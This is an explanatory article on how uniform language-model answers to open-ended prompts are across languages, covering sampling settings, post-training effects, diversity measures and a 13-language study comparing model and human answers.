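# Uniformity in multilingual language-model outputs: how the variety of answers changes with the prompting language

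## What it means for a model's answers to be uniform in many languages

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them for things that have many good answers, such as a name for a shop, a wedding toast or a bedtime story. When a model receives the same open-ended request many times, its answers tend to resemble one another, and they also tend to resemble the answers of competing companies' models. Most of the early evidence for this came from English. This raises the questions of whether answers are more or less alike when the request is in Japanese, Basque or Swahili, and whether answers in different languages draw on different cultures or repeat one culture in translation.

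In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found clear uniformity in stories written by four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They sent each model five near-identical English prompts, 1,000 times each, and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, and 56% of the Claude model's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In total, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven words (three first names, seven occupations and "lighthouse").

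Human fiction does not explain the list of eleven words. "Elias" is about 900 times more frequent in the generated stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the public training data of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute. The eleven words were most concentrated in the stories from the last phases of training, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno guess, but did not test, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper. They deliberately studied only English, so their data cannot show whether a request in Polish also produces lighthouse stories.

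### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

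P(answer | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents all the texts a model could produce as a tree, with probability spread over the branches. Asking the same question fifty times is like taking fifty walks down the tree. Output diversity, or how much the answers vary, is low when a few branches hold most of the probability.

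Two settings affect which token is drawn. *Temperature* (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to one. *Top-p* keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and the probabilities for the next word are 60% for "river", 25% for "thief", 10% for "weaver" and 5% for "sandwich". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "river" rises to about 83%. At 2, "river" falls to about 43% and "sandwich" rises to about 12%. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, only the first three words can be drawn.

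Raising the temperature to make answers less uniform promotes rare bad words as well as rare good ones, and the bad ones accumulate over a few hundred tokens. Rios-Sialer, reviewing earlier experiments, notes that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. In the extreme case, the output is degenerate, meaning broken or in the wrong language, and looks varied because it is incoherent. This is a minor problem in English but a much bigger one in languages that a model handles badly.

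### What training does to the range of answers

In pretraining, a model adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well in raw text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the usual order as fine-tuning on written examples of instructions and answers, then preference optimisation on ranked answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs.

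Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity Olmo 3 loses at each stage of post-training, using the copies that the Allen Institute publishes from every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The average distance between two answers from the same model was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished version that reasons before answering, and 0.11 for the finished version that answers directly. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity at fine-tuning, on examples from only two teacher models. The direct version lost 38% at fine-tuning and another 23% at preference optimisation. Versions that skipped both stages and were trained only with reinforcement learning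 kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

Some of that loss of variety is welcome, since a model's answers also become more uniform when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the drop on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

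Fortier and colleagues doubt that post-training creates the favourite answers. They fine-tuned a base model on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed only the form of a metaphor, with none on the five topics they would test. The model still settled on a preferred image for four of the five topics. When they added a single example that called time a sandwich, the model did not adopt the image and used "river" in 48% of its metaphors. It adopted the sandwich only after they had included five to seven copies of the example. They conclude that the preferences form in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings them out and strengthens them. This is consistent with the Olmo 3 figures, which show when diversity falls but not where the favourite answer came from.

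Pretraining text is spread very unevenly across languages. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, runs a language detector over its HTML pages and counts each page under its main language. English accounts for 42.1% of these pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Chinese has 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. German and Japanese have larger shares of pages than of speakers. A language's resource level, the amount of digital text that exists in it, is therefore only loosely related to its number of speakers.

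Language models lean more towards English than the web does. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining documents were about 90% English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda had a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download, write 100,000 texts each without a prompt, and counted the languages. English made up a much larger share of these texts than of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is an indirect way to estimate the mix of languages in the training data, but for Llama 2 it reproduced the published ranking fairly well. The lean towards English leaves models less competent in other languages. One Llama 3.1 model solved 78.8% of a set of school maths problems in English and 53.2% of the same problems in Japanese.

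### Three comparisons, and three meanings of "native"

People who call a model's answers uniform may mean any of three kinds of similarity. Within-model similarity is the average similarity of the answers one model gives when repeatedly given the same prompt. Between-model similarity compares different models' answers to the same prompt in the same language. Cross-language similarity compares the meaning of answers to the same question in different languages, and the case of interest here is a single model asked in each language.

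Within-model similarity can be high even when cross-language similarity is low. For example, a model asked ten times in English and ten times in Japanese what to cook for the neighbours might answer lasagne every time in English and curry rice every time in Japanese. Within-model similarity would then be at its maximum in both languages, while cross-language similarity would be low. If the model instead picked at random from the same five dishes in both languages, its answers would vary within each language, but the range of answers would be the same in both. Switching languages would give a user new ideas in the first case but not in the second. Only between-model similarity is relevant to whether trying another company's chatbot would help.

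"Native language" is also ambiguous. Suppose a Kenyan whose first language is Swahili asks a chatbot, in English, how to behave at a wedding in Japan. Swahili is native to the user. English is native to the model in the sense that it is a dominant language, meaning that it made up a large part of the training. Japanese is native to the country that the answer is about, which makes it the local language. The prompting language, in which the user writes the request, could be any of the three. A finding that models give more varied answers "outside their native language" is about dominant languages, while a finding that they know more about a country when asked "in its native language" is about local ones, so the two can seem to conflict and both be true. For a question about American weddings, English is both the dominant and the local language, which is one reason why researchers working only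 in English seldom had to distinguish the two.

### The English result of 2025

The current debate goes back to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests, all in English, from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with chatbots. More than half of the requests ask for creative content, and others ask for brainstorming, explanations or speculation. For 100 of the requests, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per model from more than 70 models (25 of which they report in detail), at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They then compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the texts, by cosine similarity. This score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts.

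In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that a model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers said that time is a river, and a smaller group involved weaving. Min-p, a sampling method designed for variety, drops tokens that are improbable relative to the most likely one. Even with min-p at temperature 2.0, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

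To put a similarity of 0.8 in context, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but they say this only gives a sense of scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in answers from 43 of the original models. They compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

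Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the answers form two clusters. "River" appears in 90.2% of the original answers and weaving in 3.3%, so there is one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones. This correction doesn't make the models look much more inventive. They see a more serious gap in the fact that nobody had asked people the same questions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does so constantly may be copying them faithfully. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, have since run the test in 13 languages with human answers for comparison.

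Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) sent the 100 Infinity-Chat requests to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They also gave the models the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They took one answer per model and prompt, and compared only models from different providers released at around the same time. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest on the uses task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Infinity-Chat. The distance also fell in all 1,000 reruns with different models representing each provider.

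That is evidence of rising between-model similarity in English, and most of it comes from one task. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's full list of uses as a single text and did not control for length, so some of the convergence could come from how newer models lay out a list. Within-model similarity seems not to have changed, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured 0.805 on 15 newer models, close to the 2025 result. Research on the factual claims in models' answers has found that those claims are becoming more diverse.

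### Two opposite expectations

Nothing in the English results says which way other languages should go, and there are respectable arguments for both directions.

A model trained on little Basque text has few examples to learn from of Basque stories, jokes or ways of answering a given question. Its probability should therefore be concentrated on the few answers it has learned. By this reasoning, within-model similarity rises as a language's resource level falls, and speakers of small languages get the least varied answers.

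The opposite argument starts from post-training, which also relies heavily on English examples. If post-training causes most of the loss of variety, and its effects carry over only partly to other languages, then a model prompted in Basque should behave more like its base model and give more varied answers. The Olmo 3 figures show how much variety could be regained. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this argument. It finds that most models give more varied answers to Infinity-Chat requests when they reason in languages farther from English, although the language of reasoning is not the same as the prompting language.

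If Fortier and colleagues are right that a model's favourite answers form in pretraining, and that thirty examples of a format are enough to bring them out, then lighter post-training in Basque does less to reduce uniformity than the second argument assumes. Both mechanisms could also operate at once and cancel out, so equal scores in Basque and English would not prove that language makes no difference. Degenerate output further complicates the test, because a model that writes broken Basque will appear to give more varied answers, as the hopeful view predicts.

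Both arguments concern variety within one language. We can infer little from them about how similar a model's answers are across languages, because a model that knows few Basque answers might repeat those few or might translate what it would have written in English.

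## How the variety of answers is measured across languages

To test whether a model's answers are more varied in Basque than in English, researchers need a number for how varied each set of answers is. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantify diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. It sorts the measures with a scheme already used in ecology and economics, which splits diversity into three properties. *Variety* is the number of kinds, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread over the kinds, and *disparity* is how different the kinds are from each other.

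In a set of fifty metaphors about time, variety is the number of different images. Balance is how evenly the metaphors are spread across those images, so it is low if 45 of the fifty use "river". Disparity is how different the images are from one another, so it is lower for a river and a stream than for a river and a sandwich. The papers in the survey mostly count kinds (78 papers) or average the distances between items (52), and only three measure balance by itself. Two papers can therefore report different results for the "diversity" of the same answers and both be correct.

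### Average similarity between pairs

The English result of 2025 rests on mean pairwise cosine similarity. For n answers with embeddings z₁ to zₙ, it is:

mean similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (|zᵢ| |zⱼ|)

Within-model similarity compares one model's 50 answers with each other, which makes 1,225 pairs. For between-model similarity, Davey and colleagues pair each of one model's 50 answers with each of another model's, which makes 2,500 pairs. Cross-language similarity can use the same cosine measure, with one answer of each pair in English and the other in a language such as Japanese. This works only if the embedding model gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector.

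Embeddings capture what a text is about better than what it asserts. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025) gives the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory", which has a similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with "not" added. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" still leaves a similarity of about 0.81. Answers that contradict one another can therefore look highly uniform.

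Davey and colleagues add a measure that needs no embedding. It lists every run of four consecutive characters in each answer and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

J(i, j) = |Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ| / |Gᵢ ∪ Gⱼ|

Here Gᵢ is the set of four-character runs (4-grams) in answer i. The final score is again an average over all pairs. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" each contain 12 runs, counting spaces, and share seven of them, so their similarity is 7/17, or 0.41. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like water" share none and score zero, although they express much the same idea. The measure therefore detects stock phrasing but misses ideas shared in different words. Its advantage is that it has no learned component that might work better in English than in other languages.

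### Counting kinds of answer

The alternative is to sort answers into classes first, so that the members of a class are interchangeable, and then count the classes. With C classes among M answers, the distinct score is:

distinct score = C / M

The measured variety depends on how answers are sorted into classes. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, a test of 1,100 English prompts that have many good answers. They put two answers in different classes only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the human label on 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to an appendix.

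NoveltyBench samples ten answers and reports C itself. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* uses the same classifier but reports C/M, where M is normally 15. It also compares each new answer with every earlier one, whereas NoveltyBench compares it with one random member of each class. The extra comparisons give each answer more chances to match an existing class, so they probably produce fewer classes. Scores with different M are also not comparable, because new kinds of answer become rarer as sampling continues, so C/M falls even when the model is the same.

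The distinct score also ignores how evenly the answers are spread across classes. Suppose one model's ten answers fall into classes of seven, two and one, and another's into classes of four, three and three. Both models score 3/10, even though only the first gives the same answer most of the time.

Entropy captures the difference. If pᵢ is the share of answers in class i, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the 7/2/1 split, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80. For the 4/3/3 split, the total is 1.09. Normalised entropy is H divided by its largest possible value, ln K, where K is the number of possible classes. The effective number of answers, exp(H), is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy.

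| Measure | Split 7/2/1 | Split 4/3/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct score, C/M | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Entropy, H | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Normalised entropy, H / ln 3 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mean cosine, if pairs score 0.9 within a class and 0.7 across classes | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The similarities in the last row are invented, though 0.7 is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers that express different ideas. In the first set, both answers belong to the same class in 22 of the 45 pairs, compared with 12 in the second set. The effective number of answers is a third higher in the second set, but the mean cosine is only 0.05 lower. A small difference in mean cosine between two languages can therefore correspond to a sizeable difference in the variety of answers users see.

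Normalised entropy suits multiple-choice questions, where the number of possible answers, K, is known. *Language of Thought* uses it on a scale from 0 to 100. For questions about everyday life in different countries, each option belongs to one or more countries, and the entropy is calculated over countries. For questions from the World Values Survey, it is calculated over the answers themselves. High entropy shows only that the answers are spread out, since a model that picked options at random would score close to the maximum, and the paper describes entropy as a proxy for cultural pluralism. For open questions K is unknown, and the score depends heavily on the value chosen. The 7/2/1 split scores 0.73 if three answers are possible and 0.35 if ten are.

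The effective number avoids that choice and is easy to interpret. Going from four equally common answers to eight raises entropy by only half, from 1.39 to 2.08, but doubles the effective number. Wright and colleagues chose it for this reason. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to common answers. For the 7/2/1 split, the Hill number that gives common answers no extra weight is 3, the number of classes. The effective number is 2.2, and the next standard Hill number, which gives common answers more weight, is 1.9. Estève and colleagues suggest that language researchers look to ecology, where researchers now commonly plot the whole range of Hill numbers instead of reporting one score.

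None of these counts includes disparity, which is how much the groups of answers differ from one another. If the sorting step puts "river", "stream" and "brook" in separate groups, they count as much as "river", "thief" and "sandwich".

### Allowing for answers that have not yet appeared

Comparing models on the same number of samples can understate the difference in how varied their answers are. Ten samples may include nearly every answer a repetitive model produces but miss many that a more varied model would produce.

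Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in two forests. Their solution, which Wright and colleagues adopt, is to estimate *coverage*, the share of all future answers that would fall into classes already seen. The estimate depends on how many classes have appeared exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂) among n answers:

coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × [(n − 1) f₁ / ((n − 1) f₁ + 2 f₂)]

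Classes that have appeared only once are a sign that others have not yet appeared. In the 7/2/1 split, one class appears once and one appears twice (f₁ = f₂ = 1), so coverage is 1 − 0.1 × 9/11, or about 92%. In the 4/3/3 split, no class appears only once, and the estimate is 100%. To compare the two at equal coverage, we discard answers at random from the 4/3/3 set until its coverage also falls to about 92%, which happens when between five and six answers remain. Its effective number is then about 2.7 on average, still clearly above the 2.2 of the 7/2/1 set. Ten answers are too few for this method to be reliable. In the extreme case where all ten are different, estimated coverage is zero, and we learn almost nothing from the sample about how many other answers exist.

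Wright and colleagues work with far larger samples. They prompt a model about a topic in 200 different ways, and another language model splits the responses into single claims. Two claims fall into the same class if each implies the other, so a claim and its negation go into different classes. The sorting is good, but in their checks about 14% of the unsorted claims belonged in an existing class. Each such error adds a class and raises the effective number.

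### Which differences people notice

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, checked several automatic measures against human judgement. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or meaningfully different. Jain and colleagues computed how well each measure's ranking of the pairs agreed with the majority label, where 1 is perfect agreement. Embedding distance scored 0.78, vocabulary overlap 0.63, the NoveltyBench classifier 0.60, and a measure based on how well a file-compression program shrinks the two texts 0.28.

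Language models did best as judges, at 0.90 to 0.94, when their instructions defined a meaningful difference for the type of task. This means a different correct country for "name one Spanish-speaking country", a different method with the same result for a maths problem, and a different theme, tone or structure for a riddle. For "what is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", the answers should not differ. The NoveltyBench classifier did worst, at 0.13, on questions with several correct answers, where embeddings reached 0.82. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so these detailed figures are uncertain. The overall ranking is more reliable and gives some support to studies that use embeddings, at least for telling which of two pairs of answers is more alike.

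A judge that works well in English may work poorly in Basque. The NoveltyBench classifier, for example, was trained on answers to English prompts. *Language of Thought* avoids this problem by having the model reason in various languages but always write its final answer in English. The same English classifier then processes all the answers, which makes the scores comparable. But because the answers are all in English, the scores do not directly measure output diversity in any other prompting language.

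### What distorts a comparison between languages

When a model answers in Basque or Japanese, several factors besides the ideas in its answers affect the similarity score. Some of them affect human and machine text alike. The homogenisation gap helps with these because it subtracts the similarity of human answers from the similarity of model answers in the same language. For example, Davey and colleagues found that the number of tokens a language needs per sentence predicted the raw within-model similarity, but it shifted the human answers in the same direction and largely cancelled out of the gap. Subtraction does not help with factors that affect only the human answers or only the model answers.

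The most obvious worry is the embedding model. A model trained mostly on English may make only coarse distinctions in Basque and place quite different Basque answers close together, which understates their variety. Between languages, variety can instead be overstated, because an embedding model that partly groups texts by language will make a sentence and its translation look different. Davey and colleagues repeated their within-model analysis with two more embedding models, and the gap stayed positive in all 13 languages. However, the same human answers had an average similarity of 0.657 with OpenAI's embedding model and 0.727 with another called BGE-M3, so comparing cosine similarities from studies that use different embedding models is of little use.

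Word-based measures fail in a different way, because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces will treat a whole clause as one word, find hardly any repeats and report great variety. To avoid this problem, Davey and colleagues use runs of characters, but these are not equivalent across scripts. Four letters are often less than one English word, while four Chinese characters can be two words or more. Chance overlaps are therefore rarer in Chinese, which may make the answers look more varied.

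Rich inflection also inflates the count of different words. Basque, Polish and Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so one noun can count as several different words. The type-token ratio, a popular measure of lexical diversity, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Davey and colleagues calculate this ratio for translations of the same set of sentences and use it to measure how complex a language's word forms are. Because the sentences express the same ideas in every language, differences in the ratio can only come from the languages and the translations. If a study used the ratio to compare the diversity of Polish and English answers, its results would partly reflect Polish grammar.

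The type-token ratio also falls as texts get longer, because longer texts repeat more words. Longer texts share more runs of characters by chance too, which increases the overlap between answers. In the data of Davey and colleagues, model answers averaged 2,337 characters and human answers 585, so this effect makes models look more uniform relative to people. Cutting every answer at 500 characters hardly changed the gap between models and people, but this is a rough fix. It shortened 80% of the model answers and only 38% of the human ones, so it mostly compared the openings of model answers with complete human answers.

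A limit on output length can also affect languages unequally. Davey and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens, but Basque needs roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as many tokens as English for the same sentences, depending on the model family, so the limit allows less content in a Basque answer. Five of their Qwen models also write out their reasoning before they respond, and the embeddings included this reasoning. The scores for those models therefore describe reasoning and answer together, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers them.

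Unequal sample sizes complicate the comparison with human answers. Davey and colleagues had about three human answers per prompt and 50 from each model. A measure that pools all the answers, such as the share of word sequences that are distinct, falls as the pool grows, so it would make the models look less varied simply because they gave more answers. An average over pairs of answers has the same expected value for three answers as for 50, although three give a noisier estimate.

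The other asymmetry is that the 50 answers come from one model and the three from three people, and no statistic can remove it. One person who could answer afresh 50 times would probably also repeat themselves, so this comparison makes the within-model gap larger than a comparison with one person would. Davey and colleagues defend it by arguing that people hear from many others but tend to consult the same model. I find that reasonable for studying a model's effect on society, but comparing different models with different people is a better way to test whether a model is less inventive than a person. NoveltyBench's human answers, by contrast, probably understate how much people vary, because they come from eight of the paper's authors, all at one institution.

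Prompts can be translated or written natively. Translation keeps the question the same across languages, but a question first written in English may carry English assumptions and wording. These would push the answers towards those a model gives in English and make the languages look more similar than they are. Natively written prompts avoid this problem but differ in topic. Davey and colleagues use 30 natively written prompts per language, so part of any difference between Polish and Italian may come from what the Polish and Italian volunteers happened to ask, which could make the measured difference too large or too small.

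In the study by Davey and colleagues, the smallest Gemma and Qwen models sometimes produced incoherent strings outside English, which lowered those models' average similarity. One safeguard is to use a program to identify the language of each answer, then exclude combinations of model and language with too many answers in the wrong language. This catches English answers to a Basque prompt but may miss bad Basque. Across models and languages, the share of answers in the right language was almost unrelated to translation ability (a rank correlation of 0.15), so passing the language check is weak evidence that a model writes the language well.

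### Counting only valid or useful answers

A more direct remedy is to give no credit for bad answers. Suppose a model receives the request "name a river in Spain" ten times in Spanish and ten times in Basque. In Spanish it answers Ebro five times, Tagus three times and Douro twice. In Basque it answers Ebro five times, and Tagus, the Danube, the Pyrenees, Bordeaux and an unreadable string once each.

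| Measure | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct score, all answers | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Effective number, all answers | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Valid classes divided by all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Effective number, valid answers only | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Basque users get two rivers instead of three, although the raw scores make Basque look far more varied. Dividing the two valid Basque classes by the six valid answers is also misleading. It gives 0.33, which again puts Basque ahead of Spanish, because excluding the errors makes the denominator smaller.

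NoveltyBench combines novelty and quality in a score called utility. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. For k answers, the score is:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ, summed from i = 1 to k

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i belongs to a class that has not appeared before and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. With ten answers, the first has a weight of about 0.22 and the tenth 0.03, since few users would get that far. If p were zero, only the quality of the first answer would count.

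The adjustment changes the ranking of models even in English. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the highest number of distinct answers of the 20 models in the test, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66 distinct answers and had a utility of 4.63. GPT-4o gave only 2.88 distinct answers, but its utility of 3.27 was still higher than the small Llama model's. A similar reversal seems plausible between a language that a model handles well and one that it handles badly.

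Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, drop the quality score and ask how much of the space of valid answers a model reaches. If A is the set of valid answers and A′ the set the model gives, the share it reaches is:

share of valid answers = |A ∩ A′| / |A|

This share is also called coverage, but it differs from the ecologists' estimate above, which concerns the answers a model is likely to give, correct or not. Kirsten and colleagues test it with requests about well-known people in six professions and with nine mathematical problems that have several known proofs. For the professions, they use Wikipedia's lists as a stand-in for A. Together, their ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on a list, depending on the profession.

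Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish *accessible* diversity, which comes from repeating the same prompt, from *latent* diversity, which comes from repeatedly asking for more names while listing those to avoid. The ratio of accessible to latent diversity fell as low as 0.01. But repeated requests for new names also produce errors, which a raw count would include as diversity. One small model, Qwen 2.5, gave invalid names 71% of the time when asked this way, and it also offered Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

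Validity scores need a reliable standard for what counts as valid, which is harder to get for some languages than for others. Wikipedia listed 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, while the literature contains at least 200. For names missing from the lists, Kirsten and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the person was well known, with instructions to reject anyone it did not recognise. This is a sensible guard against invented people, but the same check applied to answers in Basque could reject a real Basque poet whom GPT-4o does not recognise. It could therefore understate valid variety in the same languages where raw scores tend to overstate it.

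## The view that answers are uniform in every language, most of all where a model is strongest

Davey and colleagues claim that, in every language they tested, a model's answers vary less than answers from different people. They also claim that, among models answering in the same language, those that handle it best give the most uniform answers. Their data do not support the separate claim that a given model is more uniform in English than in, say, Polish.

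### The test in 13 languages

The human answers come from OpenAssistant2, a collection of 135,174 chat messages in 28 languages from about 13,500 volunteers. Only 13 languages had enough prompts with three or more human answers: English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, German, French, Catalan, Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, Japanese, Basque, Polish and Vietnamese. Davey and colleagues took 30 open-ended prompts in each, 390 in total, all of which volunteers had written directly in that language.

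The 23 open-weight models belong to five families: OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse, which its developers tuned for multilingual use. They range from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at the same settings as in the English study of 2025, for a total of 448,500 answers.

Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for different people's answers to the same prompts. This difference, the homogenisation gap, was 0.200 (95% interval 0.186 to 0.214). It was positive for every model and in every language, and statistically significant in 271 of the 299 model-language combinations.

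The similarity between answers from different models was 0.750, which is 0.093 higher than between answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of two people. On all 390 prompts, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different models. A user who wants a second idea therefore does better to try another model than to ask the same one again, and better still to ask another person.

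Some of this similarity probably comes from style. Davey and colleagues used the same OpenAI embedding model as Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that two model answers expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. The average between two models is only slightly above that level, so the length, layout and tone that chatbots share could account for much of the 0.093. Style alone is less likely to explain the 0.857. The comparison is rough because Schaeffer and colleagues used English prompts and a different set of requests.

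Basque is the exception, because different models' Basque answers were less alike than different people's, and this reversal was statistically significant. The within-model gap was still positive, but at 0.076 it was the smallest of the 13. A small gap could come from varied model answers or from unusually similar human ones. With 30 prompts and about three people per prompt, a few volunteers who wrote alike could shift the Basque figure noticeably.

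The within-model result does not depend on one embedding model. The average gap was 0.143 with BGE-M3, 0.200 with an embedding model from the Qwen family, and 0.141 with the measure that counts shared four-character sequences and uses no embeddings. All three gave a positive gap in all 13 languages, although the gap in Basque was not statistically significant under BGE-M3 or the character measure. Davey and colleagues calculated between-model similarity only with the OpenAI embeddings, so that result is less well tested.

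These findings show that uniformity is not confined to English, but it could still come from the English text that all of these models also learned from.

### How competence predicts the gap

The within-model gap varied a good deal between combinations of model and language, such as Gemma 3 27B in Polish. Davey and colleagues used a regression to find out what the larger gaps had in common. A regression estimates how much an outcome, here the gap for each combination, changes on average when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

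To measure competence without using the answers themselves, they had each model translate the same 1,012 English sentences into each of the other 12 languages. They scored the translations with chrF++, which counts how many short runs of characters and words match a reference translation. Scores ranged from 1.9 to 70.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a median of 50.3. The test covered 21 models because two of the Qwen models were too large for the hardware used.

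They then added three other possible explanations. They measured resource level by the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in the language, and tokenisation by the number of tokens a model needs for a set of sentences, relative to the same sentences in English. They measured morphological complexity by the type-token ratio of those sentences, which was unavailable for Chinese and Japanese.

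All four factors went into one equation, each rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. For model m and language l, it is:

gap(m, l) = b₀ + b₁ × competence(m, l) + b₂ × resource level(l) + b₃ × token cost(m, l) + b₄ × morphology(l) + u(m) + v(l) + error

The terms u(m) and v(l) let each model and each language have its own typical gap. Resource level has only one value per language, so without v(l) the regression would treat 21 models answering in Polish as 21 independent pieces of evidence about Polish, and would greatly overstate how much evidence 12 languages provide.

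The table gives the estimates of b₁, the effect of competence, in each of the three embedding spaces.

| Version of the regression | Combinations | OpenAI | BGE-M3 | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four factors, without Chinese and Japanese | 210 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Without morphology, all 12 languages | 252 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| As in the second row, with competence rescaled within each language | 252 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
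| As in the second row, excluding combinations with under 80% of answers in the right language | 230 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| As in the second row, plus the share of answers in the right language as a factor | 252 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Every estimate is positive and statistically significant. In the first row, a model one standard deviation better at a language has a gap about 0.036 larger with the OpenAI embeddings, which is nearly a fifth of the average gap. Because chrF++ scores are not comparable between scripts, the third row compares each model only with other models translating into the same language, and the estimate hardly changes.

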